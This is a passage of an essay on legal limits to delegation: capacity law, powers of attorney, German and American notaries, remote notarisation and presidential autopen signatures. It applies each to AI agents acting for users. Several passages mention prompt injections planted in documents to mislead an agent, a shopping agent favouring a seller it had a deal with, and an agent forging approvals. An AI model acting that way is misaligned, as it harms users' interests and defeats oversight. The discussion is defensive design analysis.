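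These exclusions bind relatives, carers, attorneys and the Court of Protection, which makes them stricter than the rules on wills. But each section limits only what the 2005 Act permits, and other laws may provide another route. *Excluded decisions*, the official explanatory note, gives adoption as an example. If a birth parent lacks the capacity to consent, adoption law has its own rules for doing without that consent, so the adoption can proceed without anyone consenting on the parent's behalf.

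The official reasons are brief. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* says these decisions are either "so personal to the individual concerned" or governed by other legislation. *Sections 285 and 286*, a note on the equivalent law in Northern Ireland, says it would be "inappropriate" for anyone but the person directly involved to make many of them. The existence of other legislation explains section 28 of the Mental Capacity Act, because compulsory psychiatric treatment has its own safeguards. Calling the other decisions "so personal" comes close to repeating the rule. Under the same Act an attorney may decide where someone lives, whom they see and, with express authority, whether doctors keep them alive, and it is hard to see how a vote in a local election is more personal than those decisions.

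A better explanation may be what happens if nobody decides. An unconscious patient may need a decision about surgery today, and delay could be fatal. If nobody may marry on a person's behalf, that person stays unmarried, which may be a loss but is one the law can safely allow. Adoption fits this pattern, since a child can't wait indefinitely for a parent to recover, and the law provides a way to proceed.

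There is a further reason to stop people from voting for others, and it has little to do with intimacy. A care-home manager who voted for forty residents would have forty-one votes, which would be unfair to other voters even if the manager guessed every resident's wishes correctly. Britain does let a voter who will be away appoint a proxy to vote at the polling station. The proxy is legally a messenger, but can in practice choose how to vote, because the ballot is secret and nobody can check that it was marked as the voter asked. Election law limits that risk by capping how many people one person can act for.

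A voter may ask an AI assistant for advice, follow it and cast the ballot, and the vote is still the voter's own. If the law also let voters delegate the choice to the assistant, millions of ballots might depend on one company's model, even if every user had freely agreed. This objection would remain however well the assistant understood its users, because the problem is the concentration of votes. Marriage raises no comparable problem of concentration, so the rules against delegating marriage and voting have different reasons behind them.

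The Isle of Man and Northern Ireland also don't let anyone make decisions about marriage or voting for another person, but they differ over mental health. The Isle of Man Government's *Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2026) lists the same three groups of exclusions as the English Act: family matters, mental health and voting. Northern Ireland's Act has no mental health exclusion, and *Sections 285 and 286* explains that the Act is meant to replace the separate mental health order for people aged 16 and over.

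### Powers that pass only by express words

American law on powers of attorney offers a less drastic technique. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law of 2006, lets a principal grant broad authority in general terms, but section 201 holds certain powers back unless the document grants them specifically. In Delaware's version, the State of Delaware's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), an agent needs an express grant to:

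- create, change or end a trust that takes effect during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, by which a surviving co-owner takes the whole property
- change who receives an asset, such as a life insurance payout, when the principal dies
- delegate the agent's own authority, in specified circumstances, to somebody else

The official commentary, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1404*, gives a more useful reason than the English one. These powers could dissipate the principal's property or alter the estate plan. Selling a house at a fair price leaves the principal with money in its place, but giving it away leaves nothing. Changing a beneficiary is worse in one respect, because the principal may never notice and the intended recipient finds out only after the principal dies.

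The commentary also presents section 201 as part of a bargain. Banks and others must generally accept an agent's authority, and in exchange the Act doesn't require them to investigate the agent or what the agent is doing. If the bank clerk no longer asks questions, more of the principal's protection has to come from the document. Section 201 serves this cautionary function by making the principal think about the dangerous powers one by one.

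English and American law therefore limit delegation in two ways. Some acts cannot be delegated at all, whatever the person concerned wants, and others can be delegated only if the principal specifically authorizes them. The second approach lets people delegate when they have good reasons, such as a widow who wants her son to go on paying for her grandchildren's schooling. It also lets an agent with specific authority change a beneficiary, and so redirect a large sum when the principal dies, without the two witnesses a will would need.

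Express grants look well suited to AI agents, although section 201 does not currently cover them. The South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* reproduces the model act's definition of an agent as "a person granted authority to act for a principal", which excludes software. An express-grant rule would still help when instructions are vague. A user who tells an assistant to look after her finances has probably not considered whether this includes donations. Under the rule, it would not unless she said so, and an instruction to donate planted by an attacker would fall outside the assistant's authority.

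The technique works only if the words are rare enough for the user to notice. If every provider includes powers over gifts, beneficiaries and delegation in its standard terms, the user will grant them all with one tap. A closed list avoids this problem because it gives the user nothing to agree to. The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on how the grant is made, a step that English law regulates more carefully than most legal systems do.

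### One ceremony for many later acts

A lasting power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, authorises another, the attorney, to make decisions for them. It stays in force if the donor loses mental capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, written for the Act's introduction in 2007, describes how to create one. The donor must use an official form and sign a statement that they have read the prescribed information or had it read to them. The attorney also signs, acknowledging the duty to act in the donor's best interests. The donor names people to be told about the application to register the document, or states that there is nobody to tell.

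An independent third party must then certify that, in their opinion, the donor understands the power and nobody has used fraud or undue pressure. The law requires far less of a witness to a will. Finally, the Office of the Public Guardian must register the document before the attorney has any power.

Nearly all the safeguards on a power of attorney apply when it is granted. After that, an attorney with power over property can pay bills and sell shares for years without a certifier approving each sale. The law has little alternative, since the donor may later be unable to take part, and requiring formalities for every bill would make the power useless.

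An AI mandate could copy much of this. Before giving an agent control of her savings, a user might have to talk to an independent person who checks that she understands what it can do and that a relative isn't dictating the settings. A bank could check a public register to confirm that an agent with the user's password also has her authority. Donors can also write exceptions into a lasting power. In one of the Code's examples, Mrs Hutchison appoints her daughter but withholds the power to decide who may visit, because she knows her daughter is on bad terms with some of the family. A user could likewise reserve some acts for herself.

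Mrs Hutchison knew what to worry about, but someone certifying an agent at one early ceremony cannot foresee the thousands of later acts it may get through in a few weeks. An agent that makes 200 small decisions a day makes 73,000 in a year. If it makes 99.9 per cent of them as its user would have wished, it gets 73 wrong, and no certifier could have listed those in advance. Some will arise from websites that didn't exist on the day of the ceremony, or from text planted to mislead the agent, which the certifier had no chance to see.

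A human attorney also faces unforeseen decisions, which English law addresses through the attorney's continuing duties rather than the signing ceremony. Another of the Code's examples concerns a Mr Young, a long-standing member of the Green Party whose document gives no instructions about ethical investment. His solicitor, acting as his attorney, considers his known values and buys only shares in socially and environmentally responsible companies. An AI agent might well draw the same inference, perhaps more reliably. But unlike the software, the solicitor has a legal duty to consider those values and answers to a court. Copying the signing formalities for AI agents without such duties would leave out the law's safeguard for unforeseen decisions.

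The Code also attaches the power to a particular person. The donor must name an individual, not a job title such as "my solicitor", although a trust corporation may handle property. The attorney cannot appoint a substitute. AI agents fit these rules badly because a provider may replace the underlying model overnight, and an agent may pass part of a task to other agents the user has never heard of. If the user gave approval based on what one system could do and how it behaved, a major update resembles the appointment of a new attorney and is a reason to ask for the user's approval again.

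The comparison is too pessimistic about AI in one respect. Lasting powers have to work when the donor can no longer supervise anyone, while most people who use an AI agent can still check what it has done and stop it. For them, the ceremony need not be the only safeguard. It suits a general grant of authority over routine matters, excluding gifts and beneficiaries, better than an unlimited one. The ceremony would have to be the only safeguard for people who set up an agent while they are well and then develop dementia, who are also the least able to notice a bad update.

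The law could also make an agent's mandate expire after a month or so, so that the user has to review it. A Utah marriage licence, for example, lapses if the couple don't use it within 32 days, which stops them from marrying on a licence they applied for long ago. If users had to renew a mandate every month, though, many would probably give it about as much attention as they give a cookie notice.

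## The notary who must see and question the parties

The independent person who certifies an English lasting power of attorney talks to the donor once to find out whether the donor understands it. In Germany, a notary, who is a lawyer holding public office, has a longer conversation of this kind with the parties to every house sale. An American who sells a house also sees a notary, but that notary may have no legal training and will ask almost nothing about the sale.

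### Two offices with one name

Under Germany's *Federal Code for Notaries*, notaries are "independent holders of a public office" who record legal acts. They are civil-law notaries, a profession found across most of continental Europe. According to the Council of Europe, civil-law notaries check the parties' identity and legal capacity, make sure everyone consents freely, and give legal advice to all sides. The documents they draw up are strong evidence, and creditors can enforce them much as they would a court decision.

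A notary public, the kind found in the United States, need not be a lawyer and, as the Council of Europe puts it, "can only certify signatures". The signer shows identification, signs or confirms an earlier signature, and says that they are acting willingly. The notary then adds a stamp, which confirms only that the right person signed, even if the document is a ruinous contract. German notarial recording is different enough that TransLegal, a legal dictionary, advises translators writing about it in English to keep the German word *Beurkundung* in brackets.

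Germany also has the lesser service. The city of Chemnitz charges €10 to certify the signature on a power of attorney, and its page on *Public notarisations* warns that the official does not check the document's content or legal validity. German lawmakers can therefore choose which service to require for each kind of act, and they chose the fuller one for land.

### A German land sale

Section 311b of the German Civil Code requires a notary to record any contract that obliges someone to sell or buy land. The German justice and finance ministries give the reasons in their guide, *Conditions and procedure for the acquisition of real estate*. The notary protects people from hasty decisions, informs them, makes sure the contract is valid and leaves clear proof of what they agreed, which also prevents some lawsuits. The duty covers side agreements, for example about the condition of the house.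 It also covers deals that would commit someone in advance, such as a reservation agreement with a broker, because advice is of little use to a buyer who is already bound.

Before the signing, the notary discusses the terms with both sides, points out risks and alternatives, drafts the contract and looks up the plot in the land register. When a business sells to a consumer, the consumer normally receives the draft two weeks ahead, which leaves time to study it, work out the tax and have someone inspect the building. At the appointment, the notary identifies the parties, establishes that they have legal capacity and reads the whole contract aloud. The parties cannot waive the reading. They can ask questions and change the text before they and the notary sign.

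Section 17 of the German Notarisation Act requires the notary to find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal consequences and write down the parties' declarations unambiguously. The notary must also prevent mistakes and ensure that inexperienced parties are not put at a disadvantage. *Beurkundungsgesetz, Dienstordnung und Richtlinienempfehlungen der BNotK* (Lerch, 2016) reprints the section with a commentary. An American notary has no such duties, and one who is not a lawyer would break the law by trying to perform them.

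Reading a contract aloud catches some errors that silent signing misses, even now that most people can read. Vasil and Hellen Pavlinko, who signed each other's wills by mistake, would probably have noticed if someone had read the documents to them in a language they understood. It is less clear how much a buyer takes in from an hour of legal prose. TELFA, an alliance of European law firms, notes in a discussion of German case law that Swiss notaries may abridge parts of the reading, depending on the canton, so even within the profession opinions differ on whether every word is necessary. The two-week rule can also become routine. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Template German House Sale Agreement* includes a pre-written declaration by the purchaser that the draft has been available for more than two weeks.

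Under German law, a land contract made without a notary is void, but it becomes valid once the parties have properly declared the transfer of ownership and the land registry has entered the buyer as owner. The law can be more lenient here than the Pennsylvania court was with the Pavlinkos because the registry entry shows everyone who owns the land.

In Germany, the buyer pays the notary unless the contract says otherwise, and the fee follows a statutory scale that rises with the property's price. In the United States, a lender can send a notary to a borrower's home for about $50. This comparison makes the American system look somewhat cheaper than it is, because American buyers usually also pay a title company to check who owns the property, and some pay a lawyer for advice. German buyers may want their own lawyer as well, since the notary has to stay neutral and cannot bargain for either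 side.

The German procedure costs more and takes longer than the American one, but it serves all four of the classic functions. It leaves proof, forces a pause, gives the weaker party an adviser and produces a deed in a form that the land registry can process. The American notary mostly proves identity. Having to appear and show a passport may make a signer pause a little, but nobody present is responsible for noticing a bad contract.

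### Sending someone else to the notary

The German Civil Code requires two people transferring land to declare the transfer "in the presence of both parties" (English version, *Title 2. Acquisition and loss of ownership of plots of land*). The rule omits the words "in person", which appear in the Code's marriage rule, so a seller who is abroad can send a representative to the notary.

A representative who attends for a party hears the contract read and receives the notary's explanations, but the person whose money is at stake may hear none of it. German law limits this gap in several ways. An irrevocable power of attorney must itself be notarised, because granting it already commits the owner. A consumer who buys from a business must appear in person or through a "trusted person". The parties may split the contract, so that one party has an offer notarised and the other accepts it later,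 but only for a good reason. The notary must then arrange for the party who needs more protection to make the offer, because the party making the offer gets the full advice.

Software cannot currently act as the representative, because German law requires a representative to be a person. If a legislature changed that and a buyer's AI agent dialled in to the appointment, the notary would have to decide whom to advise. Reading the contract to the agent would achieve nothing, because the agent would already have processed the draft and might well understand it better than the buyer. A warning from the notary could still be useful if the agent passed it on to the buyer, and the agent might do so more completely than a relative representing the buyer would.

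If an AI agent appeared in the buyer's place, the notary could not question her. Section 17 requires the notary to find out what the party wants, but an agent can report only what its user told it, perhaps "a flat near the school for under €300,000". If she means to run a small business from the flat and the building's rules forbid it, a notary who asked about her plans could discover the conflict in a minute. The agent could ask too, but it would have to think of the question, and nobody would check whether it had.

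An AI agent would also struggle to qualify as a trusted person. That rule is meant to give the consumer someone on their side, and the agent may come from a company that earns a commission from the developer selling the flat. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent picked the more expensive item because of a deal with the seller, and a similar conflict of interest could cost a home buyer a lot of money.

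Security is another reason for the notary to talk to the buyer. During the two weeks before the appointment, a prompt injection in a sales brochure or survey might mislead even an agent that reasons well about law, but it would not affect a buyer who listens to the notary.

It seems sensible for the agent to find the flat, negotiate and prepare a list of questions, and for the notary then to advise the buyer directly. An hour of the buyer's time is little to ask for what is, for most people, the largest purchase of their lives. For a property company that buys forty flats a month, the same hour would be a nuisance with little benefit, and a legislature could reasonably let the company's agents attend alone. German law already distinguishes between businesses and consumers in this way.

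### Notarisation by video

American states have relaxed a different part of the requirement. Their notaries still have to deal with the signer personally, but a growing number may do so online. The procedure, called remote online notarisation, usually runs as follows:

1. The signer uploads the document to a platform and proves their identity by more than one method. These can include a scan of an identity document and questions drawn from the signer's credit history, such as a former address.
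2. The signer and the notary meet on a live, encrypted video call. The notary compares the face with the identity document and asks whether the person is signing willingly.
3. The signer signs electronically, and the notary adds an electronic signature and a digital seal, which is designed to reveal any later change to the file.
4. The platform stores a recording of the whole session.

The identity questions, the encryption and the recording come from model legislation by two trade bodies, the Mortgage Bankers Association and the American Land Title Association (Sexton, 2026, *Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind*). By June 2026 remote notarisation was legal in 45 states and the District of Columbia. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2022 and again in 2023 to authorise it nationwide, but the Senate passed neither, and the states went on making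 their own rules. New York, for instance, briefly allowed online notarisation broadly and then tightened its rules.

The recording is better evidence than anything an ordinary American signing produces, because a court can watch the call if the signer later claims to have been confused. The credit-history questions are weaker, especially now. They assume that only the real person knows the answers, but an AI agent with access to its user's email and bank statements could probably find out where she lived in 2014. A thief who had taken over the account could do the same, so the video call has to make up for the weakness of the questions.

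Germany allows notarization by video for far fewer transactions. Since August 2022, the founders of a GmbH, the German private limited company, have been able to complete the notarial deed online. They use an electronic identity document and a system run by the Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, and the notary still reads out the deed and explains it. House buyers must still go to the notary's office or send a representative.

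The difference between the rules for companies and houses is partly due to a 2019 EU directive that obliged member states to offer online company formation. In a 2019 publication by Notaries of Europe, a Spanish notarial leader promised that people who set up a company entirely online would keep the benefits of a notary's participation, including impartial advice and a check on legality. Notaries were prepared to give up meeting the parties in person as long as a notary stayed in the procedure. That position makes sense for advice, because an explanation loses little over a video link, but proof of identity loses more.

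### Impersonated sellers and deepfakes

A thief can steal a property by posing as its owner and selling it or borrowing against it. Thieves usually pick a property whose owner is not watching, often a vacant plot or a second home. At some point the thief has to sign a deed in front of a notary. An American notary checks whether the signer matches the identity document. The title company checks whether the signer owns the property, but it may never see the signer.

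Elise Kessler, a New York property lawyer whom Sexton interviewed, asked the claims departments of several title companies about closings, the meetings at which a sale or loan is completed. They told her that fraud was increasing in remote ones. Title industry groups also report that fraud attempts against title and settlement companies rise from year to year. These reports do not include a fraud rate for remote notarisation or a comparison with signings on paper, and more remote closings would produce more remote fraud even if each one were as safe as before. Still, the people reporting the increase see the claims and have no obvious reason to invent a problem that their own companies pay for.

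Kessler would never notarise a signature over a video call. She said AI lets fraudsters impersonate a seller and produce credentials that only an expert could tell from real ones. On a video call, the notary compares the face on the screen with the face on the identity card. A fraudster can pass this check by forging the card to match a deepfake, which is video or audio in which AI imitates a real person.

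Providers have responded with more technology. *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization* (Jadhav, 2026) describes one firm's system, which repeatedly matches the signer's face and checks for signs of a deepfake during the session, to stop a fraudster from replacing a user who has already been verified. Repeated matching should help against that kind of swap. It does little against a thief who uses a deepfake of the owner's face from the start, because the face will keep matching and the system must rely on its deepfake detector. Detectors and forgeries both improve in response to each other, so a detector that works this year may not work next year.

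The same systems would have to reject some honest users. A busy owner who sincerely wants to sell might ask her AI agent to attend the call with her face and voice. The notary would then certify that she had appeared when she hadn't, and nobody could tell her agent from a thief's. Notarisation firms would do better to keep the agent visibly separate from its user, and some have begun to sell credentials that identify an agent as an AI.

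Physical presence doesn't guarantee a proper check either. Kessler was almost as worried about notaries whom lenders hire for $50 to collect signatures at people's houses, with no link to the title company or any lawyer on the file. "Who knows what they are signing and who knows who they are," she said. She also doubted that a phone photo of an identity card is enough, but said everyone accepts one because they want deals to close. American notaries have also certified documents in bulk without watching anyone sign. A careful, recorded video session may well be safer than a hurried home visit. How well presence protects the owner depends on how much the person checking knows and whether they have a reason to take their time.

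The German procedure makes it harder for a thief to pose as a property's owner, for reasons that have little to do with meeting in person. The notary has looked up the owner in the land register, corresponded with both sides for weeks and drafted the contract, so the thief has to keep up the pretence for longer and in front of someone who knows the file. A thief with a good forged passport could still succeed.

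### What the notaries want to keep human

The Council of the Notariats of the European Union (CNUE) represents the profession in 22 countries. Its *AI Handbook for European Notaries* (2025), written for internal use, says notaries may use AI to collect basic facts about a property, arrange appointments, send bills and find the relevant statutes and cases. It says that only the notary should judge whether an AI system's output suits the situation, and that notaries must be able to "push the stop button" and disregard the output completely. If they cannot understand how a system reached its result, they should discard it.

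The handbook bases this division mainly on what AI cannot do. Its chapter on the human role says that AI does not understand what it processes, cannot put a situation into context, and lacks the empathy that makes clients trust a notary. It also says that no general AI works across every field, and that a system trained for legal research would probably be a poor choice for drafting court documents. The handbook describes the technology as of February 2025, and that last point is out of date because one general-purpose model now does both jobs. The claim about context has also become less accurate. If notaries defend their role by listing the current weaknesses of software, they will have to remove items from the list every few months as the software improves.

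The handbook's stronger argument, which it makes more briefly, is that people want "advice from and decisions by humans" and that society is sceptical of decisions machines make alone. But clients may change their minds, so the notary's legal position would be a firmer basis. A German notary is independent of both parties, has a legal duty to explain the deal to each of them, and is personally liable for getting it wrong. An AI system might explain a pre-emption right better, but at present nobody can discipline it or remove it from office. This argument holds however good the software is, though a legislature could weaken it by making the provider answer for the advice as strictly as a notary does.

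The chapter covers notaries who use AI, not clients who send an AI agent. Its warning about automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a computer's suggestion, is probably the part most relevant to clients. A buyer who has let an AI agent choose the flat, check the survey and summarise the contract may have decided to agree before arriving at the notary's office. The notary's questions would then be the only test of a decision the buyer had never really examined.

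### Whose interest the notary serves

Critics argue more simply that notaries are compulsory because they earn money from the requirement. This argument has become public in the dispute over EU Inc, a company form that the European Commission proposed on 18 March 2026. Founders anywhere in the Union could register an EU Inc online within two days, for at most €100, without having to visit a notary.

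The CNUE objected within days. Agence Europe's *Council of Notariats of EU concerned about proposed 28th regime for companies* (2026) quotes its warning of "unfair competition" with national company forms and its demand for strong checks on identity, fraud and money laundering, which it said notaries already provide. dpa-AFX's *Notare warnen vor 'EU Inc.'* (2026) reports that the German chamber warned in June of abuse and sanctions breaches. Dutch notaries were still objecting in October, after the member states agreed on a negotiating position in the Council of the EU.

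Bologa (2026), in *Europe’s EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble*, writes that notaries and trade unions lead the resistance, and that notaries object simply because the new rules would cost them business. In early November, Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, wrote an opinion for the German chamber concluding that the proposal was unlawful. "One may discount the messenger; notaries have skin in this game," Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026) remark in *Brussels should withdraw EU Inc before it goes off*. But they add that the Council's own legal service and the upper house of the German parliament also doubt that the EU has the power to pass the law. That doubt does not concern the value of notaries.

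Notaries also defend their role on economic grounds. Bormann, the president of the German chamber, and Bender, who works in its directorate, argued in 2024 that notaries save money overall, because legal certainty in advance prevents lawsuits and one neutral adviser is cheaper than two partisan ones. Both earn their living from the profession, which is a reason to want independent figures but does not make the argument wrong. The argument is convincing for a family buying a house from a developer who knows far more than they do. It is much weaker for two founders adopting standard articles that thousands of companies already use. In that case the notary mainly protects outsiders who rely on the register, and a reliable identity check could provide most of that protection at lower cost.

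The proposal has since lost many of its supporters. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that the Council's position of 23 October kept the two-day limit and the €100 cap but dropped the single European register. The position would also let member states refuse a registration under their own money-laundering rules. In November, start-up groups asked the Commission to withdraw the text, more because it had been weakened than because of notaries.

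AI agents give notaries a better argument than most of those they have used. If registering a company costs €100, an agent with a budget of €10,000 could apply to register a hundred in an afternoon, and a money launderer could use them. A notary who insisted on seeing the founder each time would make that slow and conspicuous. In a 2013 paper, the Bundesnotarkammer rejected the idea, which it attributed to admirers of English law, that notaries merely provide a "braking" function. But a brake is what is needed against bulk registration. A register could also stop the agent without a notary if it reliably identified every founder and limited how many companies one person could form in a month, and ordinary founders, who want only one company, would pay nothing extra.

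## The autopen and the signature of the US president

An American president's signature can turn a bill into law or free a prisoner. Nobody watches and certifies who signed, as a notary would, and sometimes the signature is written by an autopen, a machine with a motorised arm that holds an ordinary pen and copies a stored signature. Government offices in Washington have used autopens since the 1940s. Anyone with access to the machine can run it while the signer is on another continent, so other people need some way to know that the signer made the decision.

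### The 2005 opinion

Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", and one who objects must return it to Congress. In 2005 George W. Bush's lawyers asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, whether the president had to sign by hand. The office concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that the president must personally decide to approve a bill but may then direct a subordinate to put the signature on it, for example by autopen.

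Howard Nielson, who wrote the opinion, began with what lawyers meant by "sign" when the Constitution was drafted. The common law already let a person direct someone else to write his name for him. In 1701 an English judge held that a man could authorise someone by word of mouth to sign his name on a bill of exchange, an order to pay money, with the same effect as if he had signed it himself. English law also accepted wills signed by someone else for the person making the will. The closest case on the facts was from 1908, when Missouri's highest court upheld an ordinance that the Kansas City mayor's secretary had signed for him at his direction. The city's charter used almost the same words as the Constitution.

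In most of these cases the signer could delegate the decision as well as the writing, but a president cannot delegate the decision. Attorney General Caleb Cushing wrote in 1855 that approving a bill is "a personal act of the President", like a senator's vote. Nielson reasoned that if the law lets people delegate both the decision and the writing, it must also let them delegate the writing alone. That seems right, but he acknowledged that the old courts had little reason to separate the two. The cases therefore offer little help in checking who made a decision when someone else did the writing.

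He also compared signing with the other steps in the same clause. Congress must present bills to the president, but in practice a clerk delivers them to another clerk at the White House, and a messenger carries vetoed bills back. If signing were the only step the president had to do personally, a president on a trip could veto a bill by instructing an aide but could not approve one the same way.

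Precedent and earlier advice weighed against Nielson's conclusion. Every president until then had signed bills by hand. William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia, both later Supreme Court justices, had suggested while working at the same office that bills might be an exception to the general rule. On the office's advice, staff had twice flown a bill abroad for the president's signature, once to China and once to Turkey. Nielson answered that early presidents could not have known a bill's exact text before the paper reached them, and that the earlier opinions had confused the decision to sign a bill with the physical act of signing it. The second answer is more convincing. The first doesn't explain the flight to Turkey, mentioned in a 1999 memorandum, because staff could have faxed the text by then.

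### From presence to a list of names

At common law, someone without formal authority could sign or seal a deed for another person only in that person's presence. Nielson thought the rule was meant to keep that person in control, since someone in the room can see what the helper is doing. He argued that a president who gives a specific instruction has enough control without being present.

The opinions he relied on had moved in that direction over more than a century. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt allowed a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write to use a stamp, as long as the Secretary kept it in his own possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in front of him. Wirt conceded that a stamp is easier to forge than handwriting, and thought this might be a good reason for Congress to forbid it.

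By 1917 the official no longer had to be present. The Farm Loan Commissioner could have his signature engraved on bonds elsewhere if he identified the bonds by number or other description and satisfied himself that the certificates on them were true. In 1926 Alfred Wheat, a Justice Department lawyer, accepted a printed presidential signature on postmasters' commissions. He required the president to first direct that a named person receive a named office, and he wanted the record to show that the appointee was "the choice of the President". J. Lee Rankin, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel in 1954, suggested that the president sign one memorandum naming the new US marshals, after which a machine could sign all their commissions.

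So as the signer moved further from the document, government lawyers asked for a more exact instruction. But Rankin recommended his memorandum only as a precaution, and Nielson did not say that a document is void without such a record. The published version of the 2005 opinion omits a footnote advising how to put it into practice, so the public can't tell what records the office wanted for the autopen.

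### Laws signed by machine

Bush never used the autopen to sign a bill. Barack Obama was the first president to do so, in May 2011, when he was in France and three surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were about to expire. In January 2013, while on holiday in Hawaii, he used it to sign a bill extending tax cuts, which staff would otherwise have had to fly to him overnight. Joe Biden used it in May 2024, while in San Francisco, to sign a bill that kept the Federal Aviation Administration funded for another week.

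Some Republicans objected in 2011, but no court has ruled on whether a president can sign legislation by autopen. *What Does “Sign” Mean?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discussed Obama's plan to use the machine before it had signed anything. Such publicity is fairly good evidence that the president decided to approve the law, because a president who hadn't could hear the reports and deny them.

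### The dispute over Biden's autopen

In his last months in office, Biden granted clemency to thousands of people, in many cases by autopen. His successor, Donald Trump, said in March 2025 that some of these pardons were void, namely those for members of the House committee that had investigated the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Trump ordered an investigation in June. Biden replied in a newspaper interview in July that he "made every single one" of the clemency decisions.

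*Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) announced the results of the House Oversight Committee's own inquiry that October. The committee's Republican majority alleged that aides had concealed Biden's mental decline and taken executive actions "without his direct authorization". Fortune (2025) reported that the Republicans said record-keeping was so lax that the path of a given decision was "difficult or impossible to establish". They considered every autopen action void without evidence that Biden had decided on it, but they gave no concrete example of a policy adopted without his knowledge.

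The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) answered that 14 former officials had testified for nearly 60 hours and that none of them knew of any unauthorised use of the autopen for clemency or executive orders. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, testified that the staff secretary was responsible for documenting the president's decisions, as in the two earlier administrations he had worked for. Jeffrey Zients, the chief of staff, described "many, many meetings" about pardons. This testimony deserves some weight, but it comes largely from people whose own conduct was in question. According to the House Oversight Committee, Biden's doctor and two aides refused to answer, invoking the constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Their refusal doesn't establish that anyone misused the autopen, though it may look bad.

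Republicans alleged that Biden did not take the decisions and that he was no longer able to. The autopen is relevant only to the first allegation, because signing by hand does not help if a president is too confused to understand a pardon. On the second, Republicans often pointed to Biden's poor debate performance in June 2024, while former aides testified that he was fit throughout. The New York Times described the claim that he could not make his own decisions as made "without evidence". *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years* (Barrow, 2026) quotes Biden's own answer, "Was I able to do the job? Yes.", though he is not a neutral judge of the question.

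On 28 November 2025 Trump announced that he was terminating everything Biden had signed by autopen. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, welcomed this in the committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump’s Termination of Biden Executive Actions* (2025). A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders anyway, so the announcement mattered most for pardons, which a successor generally cannot revoke. It seems to have had little practical effect on them. Seven months later, Green (2026) complained in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden’s Pardons?*, an opinion piece very hostile to Biden, that nobody had gone back to prison and that no court had decided the matter.

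The criminal inquiry also produced little public information. In March 2026, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* quoted a source who said prosecutors had dropped it because they could not find a "legal hook". But a senior Justice Department official told CNN's Rabinowitz and Reid that prosecutors were still looking at whether aides had used the machine beyond what Biden authorised. Biden himself was not under investigation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the autopen pardons are valid, and no official finding identifies a particular pardon Biden did not approve.

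If a court takes up the question, the signature may matter less than either party has suggested. In *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a pardon does not have to be in writing. Under that holding, a defective signature cannot by itself void a pardon, and a challenger would have to show that the president never granted it.

### Deciding on many people at once

Comer also objected to a grant of clemency to about 1,500 people, arguing that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning". The committee's Democrats replied that Trump had pardoned more than 1,500 people as a group over the Capitol attack, after saying that going through individual cases would be "very, very cumbersome". They also quoted Trump as saying "I didn't sign it" and "other people handled it" about his proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law.

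The Democrats' reply fairly charges inconsistency, but it doesn't settle whether a president can decide about people without knowing their names. That probably depends on how he defines the group. If he pardons everyone convicted of a particular offence between two dates, any competent clerk will produce the same list, so the decision is his. But if he pardons non-violent offenders who deserve a second chance, whoever draws up the list is choosing who is pardoned. Rankin's memorandum avoids this problem by having the president approve the names, which works only if staff get his approval again when they change the list.

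*Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported on internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's grants. The emails are evidence of hasty work, not evidence that Biden never approved the grants. But to correct an unclear warrant, officials need a record of what the president decided, which the signature doesn't provide.

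### Who has to prove the decision

A handwritten signature is decent evidence that a particular person had the paper in front of them, while an autopen signature is evidence only that someone ran the machine. Proof that the president made the decision has to come from other evidence, such as a signed memorandum, an email sent at the time or the notes of a meeting.

When such proof is weak, the Republicans would treat an undocumented act as void, while the Democrats would treat it as valid until someone shows that it was unauthorised. For acts already done, the Democrats have the better argument. American courts usually presume that officials did their duty properly, and a prisoner has no control over how well the White House keeps its files. A prison governor also needs to be able to release someone on a warrant without investigating whether the president authorised it. Allowing officials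 to rely on a document in this way is the channelling function of a signature, and the Republican rule would remove it for every document signed by machine.

The case for the Republican demand is much stronger for future acts. A short memorandum that the president signs by hand takes little effort, and it would have settled most of this dispute. It is also better evidence than a later statement, because by the time Biden said he had made every decision, he had an obvious interest in saying so.

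### An AI agent with the signing key

A signing key is a secret number that software uses to produce digital signatures, which other people can check. An AI agent that holds its user's key is in much the same position as an aide with an autopen, except that it can sign thousands of documents in an hour. A valid signature shows that something used the key, but not that the user knew about the document.

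Suppose a company director gives her agent her signing key and tells it to sign any supplier contract that looks reasonable. The log will contain this standing permission, dated 3 March, followed by several hundred signatures. That may be enough for ordinary purchases, since the rule of attribution makes the contracts hers or her company's. But if the company's rules require the director to approve each contract over €50,000 herself, the log is no evidence that she did, because the agent could have turned down any of those contracts and still followed her instruction.

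To show that she made a decision, the record has to tie her approval to one exact text. Software can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the hash. The bond numbers served the same purpose in 1917. Her approval should name the hash, come before the signature and be valid only once. If the supplier then moves the delivery date, the new hash won't match the one she approved, and the agent has to ask her again.

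The approval must also come from something the agent cannot operate, such as a separate device that displays the contract and unlocks with her fingerprint. If the agent can write both the approval and the signature, a prompt injection could make it forge both, and the record is no better evidence than the word of the aide who ran the autopen. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to edit the stored record.

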